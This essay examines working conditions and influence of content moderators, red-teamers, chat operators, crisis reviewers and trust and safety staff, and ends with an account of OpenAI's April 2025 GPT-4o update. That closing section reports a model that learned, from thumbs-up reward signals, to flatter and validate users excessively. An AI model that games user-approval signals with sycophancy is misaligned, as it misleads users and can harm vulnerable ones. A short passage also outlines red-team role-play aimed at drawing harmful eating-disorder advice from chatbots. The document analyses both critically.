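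In a newer case, thirty former Sama workers sued Meta and Sama in August 2026 over AI training work that included labelling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes the statement of one man, called MAE in the court papers. He alleges that everything on his screen on the first day was sexual, that some of the sexual and violent material he later sorted involved children, and that when he protested he was handed a non-disclosure agreement to sign. Another document in the case forbids departing staff to discuss their work for five years. The workers want the court to cancel the agreements and award them 100 million Kenyan shillings (roughly $775,000) each. In the older case, Meta, Sama and Majorel denied the claims and said they had professionals on site to look after moderators' mental health.

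MAE lost his job on 30 April 2026 and alleges that Sama dismissed him to frustrate the workers' complaints. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama attributed its redundancies that month to losing a contract with Meta. Both accounts could be partly true. Losing a contract is a lawful reason to make people redundant, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the complaints contributed to that loss.

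This arrangement also makes it hard for moderators to bargain. A union at Sama can negotiate with Sama, but Meta can take its business elsewhere, and the moderators who get it next may be in another country. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes how more than 150 moderators in Kenya, working on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT, joined a drive to form a union in May 2023. In April 2025, unions from several countries launched the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators in Nairobi, with help from UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions. If the moderators who get Meta's business next belong to an allied union, Meta gains less by moving.

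If the ruling that Meta was the true employer survives the main hearing, it could matter more than the alliance, because it would let moderators make demands of the company that designs the work. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Oversight Lab, which campaigns on technology and human rights in Africa, pressed for a broader remedy of compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter rules for the outsourcing industry.

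### What the content does and what the job does

Lawsuits combine the images and the working conditions in one complaint, but a company that wants to reduce the harm has to know how much each contributes. If the images cause nearly all of it, the company should spend its money on classifiers that keep them away from people. If the conditions matter as much, it could prevent a lot of harm by improving them, without any new technology.

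In an often-cited 2021 paper, Steiger and colleagues compared the reported effects of moderation with those in similar professions and reviewed the available remedies. This was reasonable when there was little direct research on moderators, but it depends on how similar the professions are. Gauthier and colleagues (2025) studied moderators themselves, in one international and one American sample. They found that exposure, working conditions and a person's way of responding to stress together indicated the risk to mental health. They recommend managing exposure through better-designed software and changing the organisation's culture and pace of work.

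Their result fits the definitions, since PTSD and secondary traumatic stress require a trauma, which the content supplies, while a bad job is enough to cause burnout. Working conditions can also increase exposure to the content. If their queues are alike, a moderator with a quota of 600 items a day sees more killings than one with a quota of 300. Accuracy targets make moderators look closely at material they would rather skim, and low pay makes it harder for them to leave. One Kenyan moderator told the court that on his first day he watched footage of militants forcing five men to dig their own graves and then killing them. He carried on because he was afraid of losing his new job.

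The man also said that nobody had warned him what he would see. Misleading recruitment is a common complaint in Kenya. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre spoke to moderators there and found that many had answered advertisements for call centre agents. Moderators also described unrealistic targets, micromanagement and threats against people who asked for fair treatment. An honest advertisement would cost a company almost nothing and would let people who know they are vulnerable look for other work. Someone with no other offer may still take the job.

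Insecure hours also harm moderators. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* describes workers whom outsourcing companies put "on the bench", unpaid but required to stay available in case the company calls. Software that tracks performance influences who gets shifts, bonuses and new contracts. A moderator who slows down because a video has upset her may therefore lose next month's income.

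The effect of secrecy is easier to trace than that of other working conditions. Spence and colleagues (2023) studied how moderators who deal with child sexual abuse material cope, and found that talking to other people mattered. The moderators they interviewed found it hard to talk to anyone except colleagues. Friends and relatives might not understand, and the moderators worried about traumatising them, or even their therapists. A non-disclosure agreement adds a legal risk. Companies have good reasons to protect the privacy of users and, in abuse cases, of victims, but an agreement can forbid moderators to identify anyone and still let them tell their families what sort of work they do.

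### Counselling, blurred images and wellness coaches

Companies usually respond with counselling and with tools that soften the images, but there is little evidence on how well either works. The moderators in Spence's study had mixed views on individual therapy. They valued a clear boundary between work and home, and recognition from others that their work matters, which costs companies little. TSPA's pay survey showed that many trust and safety staff get no such help.

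The case for blurring is that a small, grey, silent image is usually less shocking than a large one with colour and sound, and that a moderator can often recognise a beheading without seeing it clearly. But Spence's interviewees thought such tools got in the way of their work. Some decisions depend on detail, such as whether a girl is 15 or 20, or whether a man on the ground is still breathing. A moderator who has to remove the blur to decide has seen the image anyway and has lost a few seconds towards meeting her quota. Blurring would probably work better if the company lowered the quota for people who use it. Mihalache and Szostak (2026) argue that companies should build well-being into the design of moderators' software from the start, with attention to repetition and difficult decisions as well as to sensitive content. A trial would be needed to show whether moderators who use such software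 stay healthier.

Rest breaks have the same problem as blurring when the other parts of the job don't change. One document in the new Kenyan case sets out a seven-hour schedule with 46 minutes for breaks and 28 minutes for well-being. By January 2026, according to the papers, the working day was eight hours and 26 minutes and the break was down to 30 minutes. At the same pace, a longer day means more exposure, and workers had less time to recover from it.

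Whether counselling helps also depends on what the moderator dares to say. A licensed therapist must keep what a patient tells her confidential even if the patient's employer pays her, except in cases such as an immediate danger to life. A wellness coach may have no licence, so what she keeps private depends largely on her contract with the employer or its contractor. The moderators raised confidentiality among their complaints to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

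Suppose a moderator admits that she has started closing violent videos before the end. A therapist would recognize this as a symptom of avoidance and help her with it. A coach who reports to the operations manager might have to report it as a quality problem, and she could lose shifts. She would quickly learn to talk about other things. The company's records would still show that she attended every session, and its managers might believe that the programme was working. A written promise about what the coach reports, and to whom, would help, but a separate clinic that tells the employer only how many people used it would be better.

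### Red-teamers

Red-teamers test AI models by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse and colleagues (2025) argue that this adversarial role can itself harm red-teamers' mental health. Unlike moderators, who judge material that other people have made, red-teamers have to help make it. To find out whether a companion chatbot will encourage an eating disorder, for example, a red-teamer might spend an afternoon writing as a starving 16-year-old, choosing each message to draw out a worse reply, such as advice on how to eat less.

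*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes the talent red-teaming requires as an "antagonistic imagination". Some testers have to study hateful groups to imitate them convincingly. This probably makes the work harder to put out of mind than a video a moderator has watched, because a tester who gets into the habit of inventing cruelty may keep doing it after work.

Pendse and colleagues look for safeguards in other occupations with similar demands, including acting, mental health care, conflict photography and content moderation. Actors often have a routine for stepping out of character after a performance, and testers could have one too. Clinicians have supervision, where they can discuss troubling cases with someone more experienced. These ideas are sensible and mostly inexpensive, but the evidence that they would help red-teamers is by analogy, as it was for moderators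 in 2021. The 2024 paper found little empirical research on how red-teaming affects people. It records that Anthropic consulted trust and safety professionals about protecting the crowdworkers in its early red-teaming, so at least one AI company has drawn on moderators' experience.

### A chat operator's testimony

The most detailed account of intimate work of this kind is *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (Asia, 2025), a testimony in which Asia describes his time as a "chat moderator" in Nairobi and quotes colleagues, seven of whom he interviewed. It appeared in the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own industry with support from research institutes in Germany and elsewhere. His own story and seven interviews can't show how common such experiences are, and nobody has tested his account in court. It is valuable because non-disclosure agreements keep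 most people in his position quiet.

Michael Geoffrey Asia trained for a career in air cargo, couldn't find a job in it, and went to work labelling data at Sama. The pay didn't cover his family's needs, so he took a second job at New Media Services. The advertisement mentioned "interactive and creative communication" with customers, but the job was to play three to five invented people at a time, men and women, and have romantic and sexual conversations with users who believed they were real. Several operators might share one persona. He would take over a conversation that had been running for days, read back through it, and continue it so that the user wouldn't notice the change.

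Asia earned five cents a message. To match the $414 a month that some Facebook moderators earned, he would have needed to send about 8,300 messages a month, or around 47 an hour through an eight-hour day. A counter on his screen showed how many he had sent. The company measured how fast he replied and how long he kept users engaged, and its rules did not allow him to refuse or skip a conversation. Asia, who is straight and religious, found some of the sexual conversations revolting. He also felt guilty about deceiving lonely people who told him about their divorces and their fear of dying alone.

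He had to agree to secrecy before he could apply, so he told his wife he was doing technical support. He typed "I love you" to strangers while she and their children slept a few feet away. Over time he withdrew from her and began to doubt his sincerity when he spoke to her. The company sometimes checked that its operators weren't bots, and during one check he found himself insisting he was a real woman, when he only had to prove he was a real person. One colleague told him that her job had damaged her church work. Another said his partner had left him and taken their two-year-old son.

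Asia suspects that the company was using his messages to train AI companions, or that some users thought they were already talking to one. He suspects this because users sometimes tested whether he was real and the company recorded everything he wrote. This evidence is weak, since people on any dating site might check whether someone is real and many employers keep records, but his account of the harm does not depend on these suspicions.

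His story also suggests that working conditions can cause harm even without graphic content. He was hurt by having to fake love under a quota without being able to refuse or to tell his wife, and he describes no murders or tortured children. If his account is typical, reducing exposure to graphic material would do little for operators like him. Asia calls for companies to disclose how these services work, and for independent review boards with real power to assess the psychological effects of AI systems before release. A right to decline a conversation would be a more modest reform and might have helped him sooner.

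### Reading the conversations of people in crisis

Reviewers of flagged chatbot conversations have a different job from both moderators and chat operators. OpenAI's Trusted Contact reviewers, for example, decide whether to alert a user's friend or relative. Proposals in California for human review of crisis chats would create more jobs like this. There is much less research on these reviewers than on moderators, so the risks they face have to be inferred from research on similar jobs.

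A moderator spends a couple of minutes on a post and usually knows nothing about the people in it. Someone who reviews chatbot conversations may read much of an exchange that has run for months, and learn that the user's mother is ill, that he has stopped going to work, and what his dog is called. Secondary traumatic stress comes from empathy, which is easier to feel for someone she knows this well. Reading less would protect the reviewer but could make her decision worse, because a message from three weeks ago may show that he is in danger. Blurring doesn't help, because she has to understand the words.

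A moderator who removes a video of a killing can protect other viewers but can't save the victim, and she may feel helpless. A reviewer of AI conversations can sometimes prevent a user's death, which makes the work more hopeful but mistakes harder to bear. If she decides against an alert and the user kills himself, she may blame herself for years. If she sends one needlessly, a relative learns something the user had chosen to tell only the AI. OpenAI's one-hour target is right for the user but puts a lot of pressure on the reviewer.

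Most of what she reads will probably be false alarms, as in the earlier example of a classifier for psychosis or mania. Much of her day would be monotonous, yet she would constantly worry that the next alarm is real. Crisis line staff face some of the same strain, but they can ask the caller questions, while a reviewer with only the transcript has to guess and may never find out whether she was right.

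An employer could help with this without slowing the alerts. It could have two people decide the closest cases, so that nobody bears the responsibility alone, and let reviewers take a break after a distressing case without losing pay. It could also tell them what happened afterwards, if it knows and the law allows it. The most useful measure might be to give reviewers a say in how the model behaves. A reviewer who keeps seeing the chatbot discourage users from calling their families needs a way to report it to the people who write the model's policies, and an answer from them. The moderators in Spence's study said that it helped when others recognised the importance of their work, and correcting the model in response to a reviewer's report would show that recognition more convincingly than offering a session with a wellness coach.

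## What interviews show about authority in trust and safety teams

A reviewer who notices that a chatbot discourages users from calling their families can report it, but whether anything changes depends on the policy staff and managers above her. Companies rarely publish their internal arguments over such decisions, so most evidence about these employees' influence comes from interviews. Shulruff and Menking analysed interviews with 47 current and former trust and safety staff, conducted between June 2023 and July 2024 for a project on the history of the field.

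Most of the 47 interviewees were experienced and fairly senior. Eighteen were directors and 12 were managers, 34 had at least ten years in the field, and 35 lived in North America. The Trust and Safety Foundation, TSPA's sister organisation, ran the study and employs both researchers. It recruited people at events and through other interviewees. People who go to conferences about their work usually like it, and their friends are likely to share their opinions. All but two interviewees still worked in technology, so the sample includes hardly anyone who quit or lost a job and left the industry. Interviewees could also remove passages from their transcripts, and they saw a draft of the paper. This helped protect people who might lose their jobs for talking, but it probably softened some of the criticism.

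These biases favour people who have done well, which makes their complaints about a lack of power more telling. If a director can't get a product changed, junior colleagues presumably have even less influence. The set questions were mostly about careers and how the field had changed, so the interviewees brought up the limits on their authority themselves. But the paper gives no count of how many did, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

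### Responsibility without the final say

The interviewees felt responsible for harms they had limited power to prevent. Nick (the researchers changed all the names) said policy decisions could destroy a community, and others mentioned suicides, stalking and mass shootings. Laura said the job often meant telling people no and having everyone angry with her.

Many interviewees said that colleagues saw them as a cost centre, a department that spends money without earning any, or as people who block new products. Teams seen as cost centres lose staff when budgets shrink, and people seen as blockers stop being invited to early meetings, when a product is still easy to change. Tanvi said she had to explain exactly why she needed support when she asked a team she didn't normally work with.

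Trust and safety teams sometimes got what they needed. Around 2014 and 2015, Islamic State's execution videos spread faster than Josh's team could remove them, because someone uploaded a new copy as soon as an old one came down. The team told the engineers to build a tool that would find every copy of a video, so that staff could remove them all at once. It helped that the whole company could see the videos and had no reason to want them. Someone who thinks a chatbot is slowly making users dependent has a harder case to make, because the conversations are private and the company may be pleased that people keep coming back.

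Staff far from headquarters have even less authority. Companies opened offices abroad for their languages and local knowledge, and to cover nighttime in California, but kept most leaders in the United States. Seema, describing India, said that even people who worked late overlapped with American colleagues for only three or four hours a day, and that decisions were made elsewhere. This could matter a great deal for emotional safety, because a sentence that looks like an ordinary complaint in English translation may be a suicide warning in Tamil, and the person who recognizes it has to reach someone with authority, who may be asleep in the United States.

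### Emotional skill as expertise

Shulruff and Menking mainly argue that emotion is part of what makes trust and safety staff experts. Earlier researchers had mostly treated it as a weakness that the work exploits. To explain what emotion contributes, Shulruff and Menking draw on the sociologist Mariana Craciun, who compared two kinds of psychotherapy and identified three uses of emotion in expert work: motivating the expert, communicating with other people, and solving the problem itself.

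The last of these uses is the least obvious. Chloe described realising that keeping up a post about women driving in Saudi Arabia would not change the law there, but might get a woman killed. If the woman asked the team to take it down, they had to find a way to remove it. A moderator who applied a rule in favour of political speech without imagining the woman's situation could easily get this wrong. Shulruff and Menking also cite Phoenix Wang's research on American 911 response, which describes a "controlled empathy" that lets staff turn a messy situation into a category a bureaucracy can process. Someone who reviews chatbot conversations does much the same when she decides whether a message is a joke, a complaint or a plan.

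This describes the work convincingly, but it may not give staff any standing with their colleagues. Chloe's judgement is a good example of the feel for cases that Wilensky valued. However, the skills on Shulruff and Menking's list include empathy, diplomacy and listening to several points of view, which a good teacher or sales manager would also claim. An engineer is unlikely to delay a release because a colleague is more empathetic.

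The evidence is also self-reported. No one compared the decisions of staff with these skills to those of staff without them. A company could test the claim by asking trust and safety staff and engineers to predict how users will misuse or be harmed by a dozen planned features, then checking the predictions a year later. If the safety staff did much better, they could use the results as evidence when a product manager dismissed their concerns as mere anxiety.

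Praising emotional skill may also make it easier to leave the burden on the people who have it. Shulruff's analysis of job postings found that companies asked for "passion" but also for people who were polite, modest and calm. Such a person will care a great deal about a problem without making much trouble over it. Cassie told the interviewers that she was free to take sick leave for her mental health but kept thinking of the people who would see the content if she didn't deal with it. Because she feels responsible for them, she does work that the company would otherwise need more staff to do. Wang found that emotional work of this kind often has low status and little recognition, especially along lines of gender, race and class. Nearly two-thirds of the 47 interviewees were women.

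Shulruff and Menking see this danger and say that employers should take responsibility for their staff's well-being. Yet they mostly recommend changes to pay, benefits, flexibility and wellness, and none of their measures would let an employee delay a launch. Tech Policy Press' *Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* compares trust and safety staff with soldiers who have acted against their own values. If an employee is distressed by carrying out decisions she thinks are wrong, an extra day off gives her only a temporary break. A say in those decisions would help her more, and it might help users too.

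### Protecting users or protecting the company

By far the most common motive in the 47 interviews was a wish to protect people. By contrast, after 64 interviews and observation of a group that included staff from several companies, Denyer Willis (2023) argued in *‘Trust and safety’* that trust and safety staff are oriented mainly towards protecting their companies. The internet has no dominant provider of security, so companies supply their own. Denyer Willis draws on Max Weber's account of the city as both a market and a fortress, whose protection lets people trade inside it. Trust and safety staff do something similar when they help strangers trust each other and decide who doesn't belong.

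The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Suppose an employee of a site for second-hand phones bans a seller who takes people's money and sends nothing. She has protected the buyers as well as the site's reputation and fees. If an interviewer asks why she does the job, she will probably talk about the buyers. A researcher who asks why the company pays her will probably conclude that it wants a market where people feel safe spending money.

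Shulruff and Menking's method was better suited to the first question. They asked interviewees why they had wanted to work in trust and safety and who had inspired them, which invites an answer about ideals. They also mainly interviewed people who had stayed in the field for a decade or more, and who may need to believe in its purpose to keep going. Denyer Willis observed practitioners as well as interviewing them, and sought to explain what the work does for a market, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Shulruff and Menking's employer exists to support the field, while Denyer Willis approached it as a critic of platform capitalism, so each may have been more receptive to one sort of answer.

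Cases where protecting users costs the company money would be a better test than either set of motives. An interviewer could ask people when their advice last reduced revenue and who made the final decision. Isaiah came close to answering this when he said his idealism had faded. He had thought he and his colleagues were pushing society forward, but came to see that they did so only "as long as it benefited the business". This suggests that staff may sincerely want to protect users and that companies let them when it is cheap. That is a serious problem at a companion app, where customers pay for attachment.

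Weigl and Bodó (2025), in *Trust and Safety*, asked whether trust and safety teams could connect the companies' interests with the public's. They drew on interviews with 19 people, from moderators to executives, including some who did not work at platforms. One of their main ideas is "facework", a term from the sociology of trust. People often trust an institution they can't inspect because of someone who represents it, as a nervous passenger may take comfort from a calm pilot. Weigl and Bodó found little facework in trust and safety because the staff lack the visibility, resources and authority to do it. Visibility is the easiest of the three for a company to supply, since it can quickly put a psychologist on its website, but representatives reassure people partly because they have authority, such as a pilot's authority to refuse to take off.

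### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Many trust and safety teams shrank soon after they had begun to organise as a profession. For *The End of Trust and Safety?* (2025), Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 people who worked on services including games, marketplaces and AI platforms about their field after the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. According to Shulruff and Menking's summary, the interviewees described insecure careers, heavy responsibility and dependence on other teams, and said that their written policies often did not fit real cases.

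Some interviewees thought they could defend safety work on commercial grounds. Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, quotes one who called the work "a profit enabler" and another who pointed out that Coca-Cola would not advertise next to a white supremacist's post. Jackson is doubtful. Advertisers left Twitter after Elon Musk bought it and cut its safety teams, but some later seemed to be returning, and Meta's share price reached a record after it loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025. Share prices are weak evidence, since investors were also excited about AI. Still, staff who justify their jobs by the money they save have little defense when an executive finds that cutting those jobs would save more.

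The usual layoff totals don't show how many trust and safety jobs were lost. The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* counts more than 40,000 lost jobs at Meta, Twitter and Google, including 21,000 at Meta, but these figures cover every kind of job. They also leave out later cuts. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes rolling layoffs at Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies.

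The figures for Twitter, which Musk renamed X, are better because Australia's online safety regulator obtained them. The Independent published the numbers for the day before Musk took over in October 2022 and for the end of May 2023. The last row of the table is the total minus the other groups, assuming they don't overlap.

| Trust and safety staff at Twitter/X | October 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
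|---|---|---|---|
| All employees and contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Everyone else | 1,063 | 438 | −59% |

The total understates the severity of the cuts. Most of the contractors who read posts kept their jobs, while four in five of the engineers who could build new protections lost theirs or left. The company could keep removing bad posts, but it had far fewer people to change the features that helped them spread. Staff in the Asia-Pacific region fell by 45%, so the offices that Seema described as far from power also lost a larger share of their staff. The eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* adds that the company cut its public policy staff by almost 80%.

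Musk's layoffs at Twitter extended well beyond safety staff. *Twitter dissolves Trust and Safety Council* (Dang, 2022) reports that by mid-December 2022 he had laid off about half of the company, around 3,700 people. More than a thousand others resigned, including Yoel Roth, the former head of trust and safety. Roth then faced severe harassment, which several Platformer readers gave as a reason people in the field stay quiet. An owner who is in a hurry to save money and free to cut staff can get rid of most of a safety team without disliking it.

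### The end of Twitter's outside council

Twitter also took outside advice through its Trust and Safety Council, formed in 2016, which grew to about 100 independent organisations. These volunteers advised the company on hate speech, child exploitation, suicide, self-harm and other problems. By 2019 some of them were complaining that they had gone months without updates and that members in some regions could not reach anyone at the company. In a letter quoted in *Network Platform Governance* (2023), they wrote that the council had "eroded to practically nothing". This was three years before Musk arrived, under managers who presumably saw themselves as supporters of the council.

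After Musk's takeover, Twitter repeatedly rescheduled meetings of its Trust and Safety Council. On 8 December 2022, three members resigned publicly, saying that users' safety was declining. The same day, Twitter confirmed a council meeting for the following Monday. After the resignations, Musk accused the company's critics and former leaders of having failed to act on child exploitation, and the three became targets of online abuse. *Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2022) reports that less than an hour before Monday's meeting, members received an email, signed only "Twitter", saying that the council was not the best structure for getting outside advice.

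Sixteen former members replied in CDT's *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022) that they had never decided what happened to particular posts and had no say in how much Twitter spent on fighting child abuse. So people outside the company had taken the blame for decisions they had no power to make, much as Shulruff and Menking's interviewees felt responsible for products they couldn't control.

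Twitter's council could only give advice, as OpenAI's expert council does now. Alex Holmes, a member of Twitter's council, said that it had never been a governing body. His description is more accurate than that of Patricia Cartes, who had set up the council and said that its closure meant there were "no more checks and balances", because a check has to be able to stop something. The council would still have had no vote if it had been given fixed terms, a notice period and a right to publish its advice, but closing it would have been slower and more embarrassing, and the public would have known what advice the company had lost.

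### How responsible-AI staff gain influence and lose it

Responsible-AI staff, who try to make AI products fair and safe, have had similar difficulties. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom did or had done this work at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without that focus and gave an outside view of the responsible-AI staff. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, but many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the people with the worst stories may be missing.

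Product teams were usually friendly to the ethics staff interviewed and said they wanted to help, but the staff could not require anything of them. Ali and colleagues call these staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for each change themselves. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, identified the most influential person on a team and made sure that person was there when he presented his results. Kate learned each team's jargon and avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics". She told engineers she was there to help them make a better product, a goal they would not object to. Others made their testing tools as easy as possible to use.

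These tactics sometimes worked, but they made safety depend on personalities. The ethics staff spent their time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that didn't. This was a sensible use of each person's time, but it protected the public poorly, because a team that doesn't want advice may well be the one that needs it most. Siva, a director at a large company, said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced there, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. When Ali and colleagues asked product managers they knew at large technology companies about such teams, only one of the six who replied had heard of one at their own company.

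Launch dates were the first obstacle. Product managers controlled the schedule and the budget, and often consulted the ethics staff only when a model was finished. Advisers can propose a different design if they are consulted at the start, but a week before release even a good suggestion means delay, and they can do little except ask a senior person to accept one and disappoint investors. Morgan, a former ethics worker, said no vice president wanted to defend a team that was getting in the way of somebody else's launch.

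Metrics remain a problem after launch. A company often chooses a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, and judges its staff by their contribution to it. James, an intern at a company that depended on engagement, had to look for evidence that the harm prevented by adding friction to the product would outweigh the lost engagement. He never saw strong enough evidence. The comparison was unfair because lost engagement shows up at once, while the harm is uncertain and may happen offline months later.

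The same thing could easily happen with a chatbot. Suppose a company tries a version that suggests calling a friend after two hours of conversation. Within a week the company will know whether people are chatting less, but it may never find out whether they are less lonely. Unless someone senior has decided in advance to accept a loss, the company will probably keep the old version.

Dave had heard that everything would change if the chief executive made an ethical measure one of the company's North Star metrics. It might, but a target also gives people a point at which they can stop. When one interviewee recommended fairness tools to engineers, they asked him whether the target was 80% or 85%, and such questions often had no clear answer. A team with a target for replies to single messages about suicide could meet it without ever looking at long conversations, where models do worse.

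Reorganisations undo the progress that staff make despite all this. Technology companies move teams around often, believing that constant adjustment improves an organisation as it does a product. James had three bosses in three months. This is a nuisance for an engineer, whose code still runs afterwards, but an ethics worker's influence depends largely on colleagues who trust her, and a reorganisation can move them all to other departments. She then has to start again with strangers who have their own launch dates. The 2022–23 layoffs sometimes removed the ethics staff as well. Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs raise new alarms about how platforms protect users* reports that Microsoft cut a key team working on ethical AI products.

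When persuasion fails, workers can only object loudly, at personal risk. Dave left the company where he had started the work on AI ethics because he expected to find a problem just before or after a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several companies, thought that people from marginalised groups often felt the strongest duty to speak up. They also had less room to be blunt, and she described having to answer hostile colleagues with great tact.

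### What a formal process could change

A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked under a stricter system. Product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start, and if it showed a sensitive use, a committee had to approve the product. Most who described this arrangement liked it. It could catch problems that might otherwise have been missed, especially while many staff were still learning about the subject. Many also saw the established reviews for privacy and security as a model.

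Shulruff and Menking's interviewees were more wary of formal procedures. Erin expected professionalisation to make the field less flexible, and others said that automation, outside vendors and compliance had left less room for creative solutions. The disagreement is partly about who has to follow the procedure. Reviewers lose some discretion when a rule tells them exactly how to classify each message, but they gain influence when a product manager needs their approval before a release. A company can adopt many rules that restrict reviewers and call the result professionalisation without giving its staff any more power.

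Regulation could give trust and safety teams more authority, but it could also narrow their work. Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that the threat of fines would make executives take them more seriously, and some wanted legal standards to settle recurring arguments about thresholds. Weigl and Bodó, however, fear that the work could become a performance of legal compliance. Tech Policy Press' *Is Trust & Safety Dead or Just Evolving?* (2025) responds to similar worries from the legal scholars Citron and Waldman, arguing that recent harms came from companies' apparent lack of concern about consequences, not from a culture of compliance. That is fair for the past few years, when many companies were cutting back voluntarily, but teams may still get money only for what a regulator measures. If a regulator measures how quickly a company answers complaints, for example, the team will have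 little trouble paying for complaint software but may still struggle to get anyone to look at users who are too attached to a chatbot to complain about it.

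## Testers and clinicians in the release of ChatGPT models

In May 2025, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a rare account of a company overruling its own experts. OpenAI admitted that it had launched an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, although some of its testers felt that something was wrong. It had just withdrawn the update because it made the chatbot far too sycophantic. That November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported the employees' side in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former staff, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

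### The update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. In the last stage of training, "reward signals" score the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's character. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

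Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Staff called the winning version HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The offline tests, which don't involve real users, generally looked good too. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, though researchers at the company were already studying emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, but some covered subjects such as suicide and health.

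Experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, also tried the model by hand in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged it and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the testers were frank with each other and vaguer in the formal review. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT was already supposed to avoid sycophancy, so overruling a clear warning about it would be harder to excuse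 than the understandable mistake of overruling a vague feeling about tone.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided to launch because of positive signals from users. Neither account names the person who had the final say, so outsiders can't tell whether that person heard the warning from the testers themselves or only a summary of it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's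 first public explanation, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. OpenAI disclosed those doubts in a longer account on 2 May.

The rollback returned ChatGPT to an earlier version, called GG inside the company, which OpenAI had released in late March. Chief executive Sam Altman himself wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the version that had embarrassed the company but left hundreds of millions of people using a model with a milder form of the same fault.

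### Why approval outweighed unease

A manager deciding whether to release HH had to weigh users' measured preference for it against the impressions of a few colleagues who had tested it and could not say how many people it would harm, or how badly. By April 2025 the share of people who came back daily or weekly had also become an important measure for Turley's product team, so HH's success with users was progress towards a goal as well as evidence of quality.

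But users' approval is poor evidence against sycophancy, because people tend to like it. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate updates are too sycophantic, and these win 90% of their trials with users, while sound updates win 60%. The winners would be 18 sycophantic updates and 48 sound ones, so the chance that an update is sycophantic would rise from 20% before the trial to 27% after a win. Suppose also that testers feel uneasy about 70% of the sycophantic winners and 20% of the sound ones. They would object to about 13 sycophantic updates and 10 sound ones, so their unease would raise the chance of sycophancy to 57%. These figures are invented, but a win raises the chance of sycophancy whenever flattery helps an update win. A good trial result therefore can't cancel the testers' warning, and may even be a small reason to take it more seriously.

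OpenAI also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then judged it partly by the same kind of clicks from people in the trial, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment was bound to do well.

The ten false alarms in the example are the best defence of the manager. If the company obeyed every uneasy tester, it would hold back many good updates, some of them only because a tester disliked the style. A sensible response to unease would have been to delay for a week and test for the specific fault. Anthropic had been testing its models for sycophancy since 2022, so OpenAI could have done the same.

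Having data did not always help staff get changes made. In late 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The researchers considered prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI adopted the idea months later, after reports of severe harm to some users.

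The colleagues had a point, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more without it making them lonelier. But a reminder to take a break is easy to add and remove. The company required much less proof to release HH than to add this small precaution, and it could easily have done the reverse.

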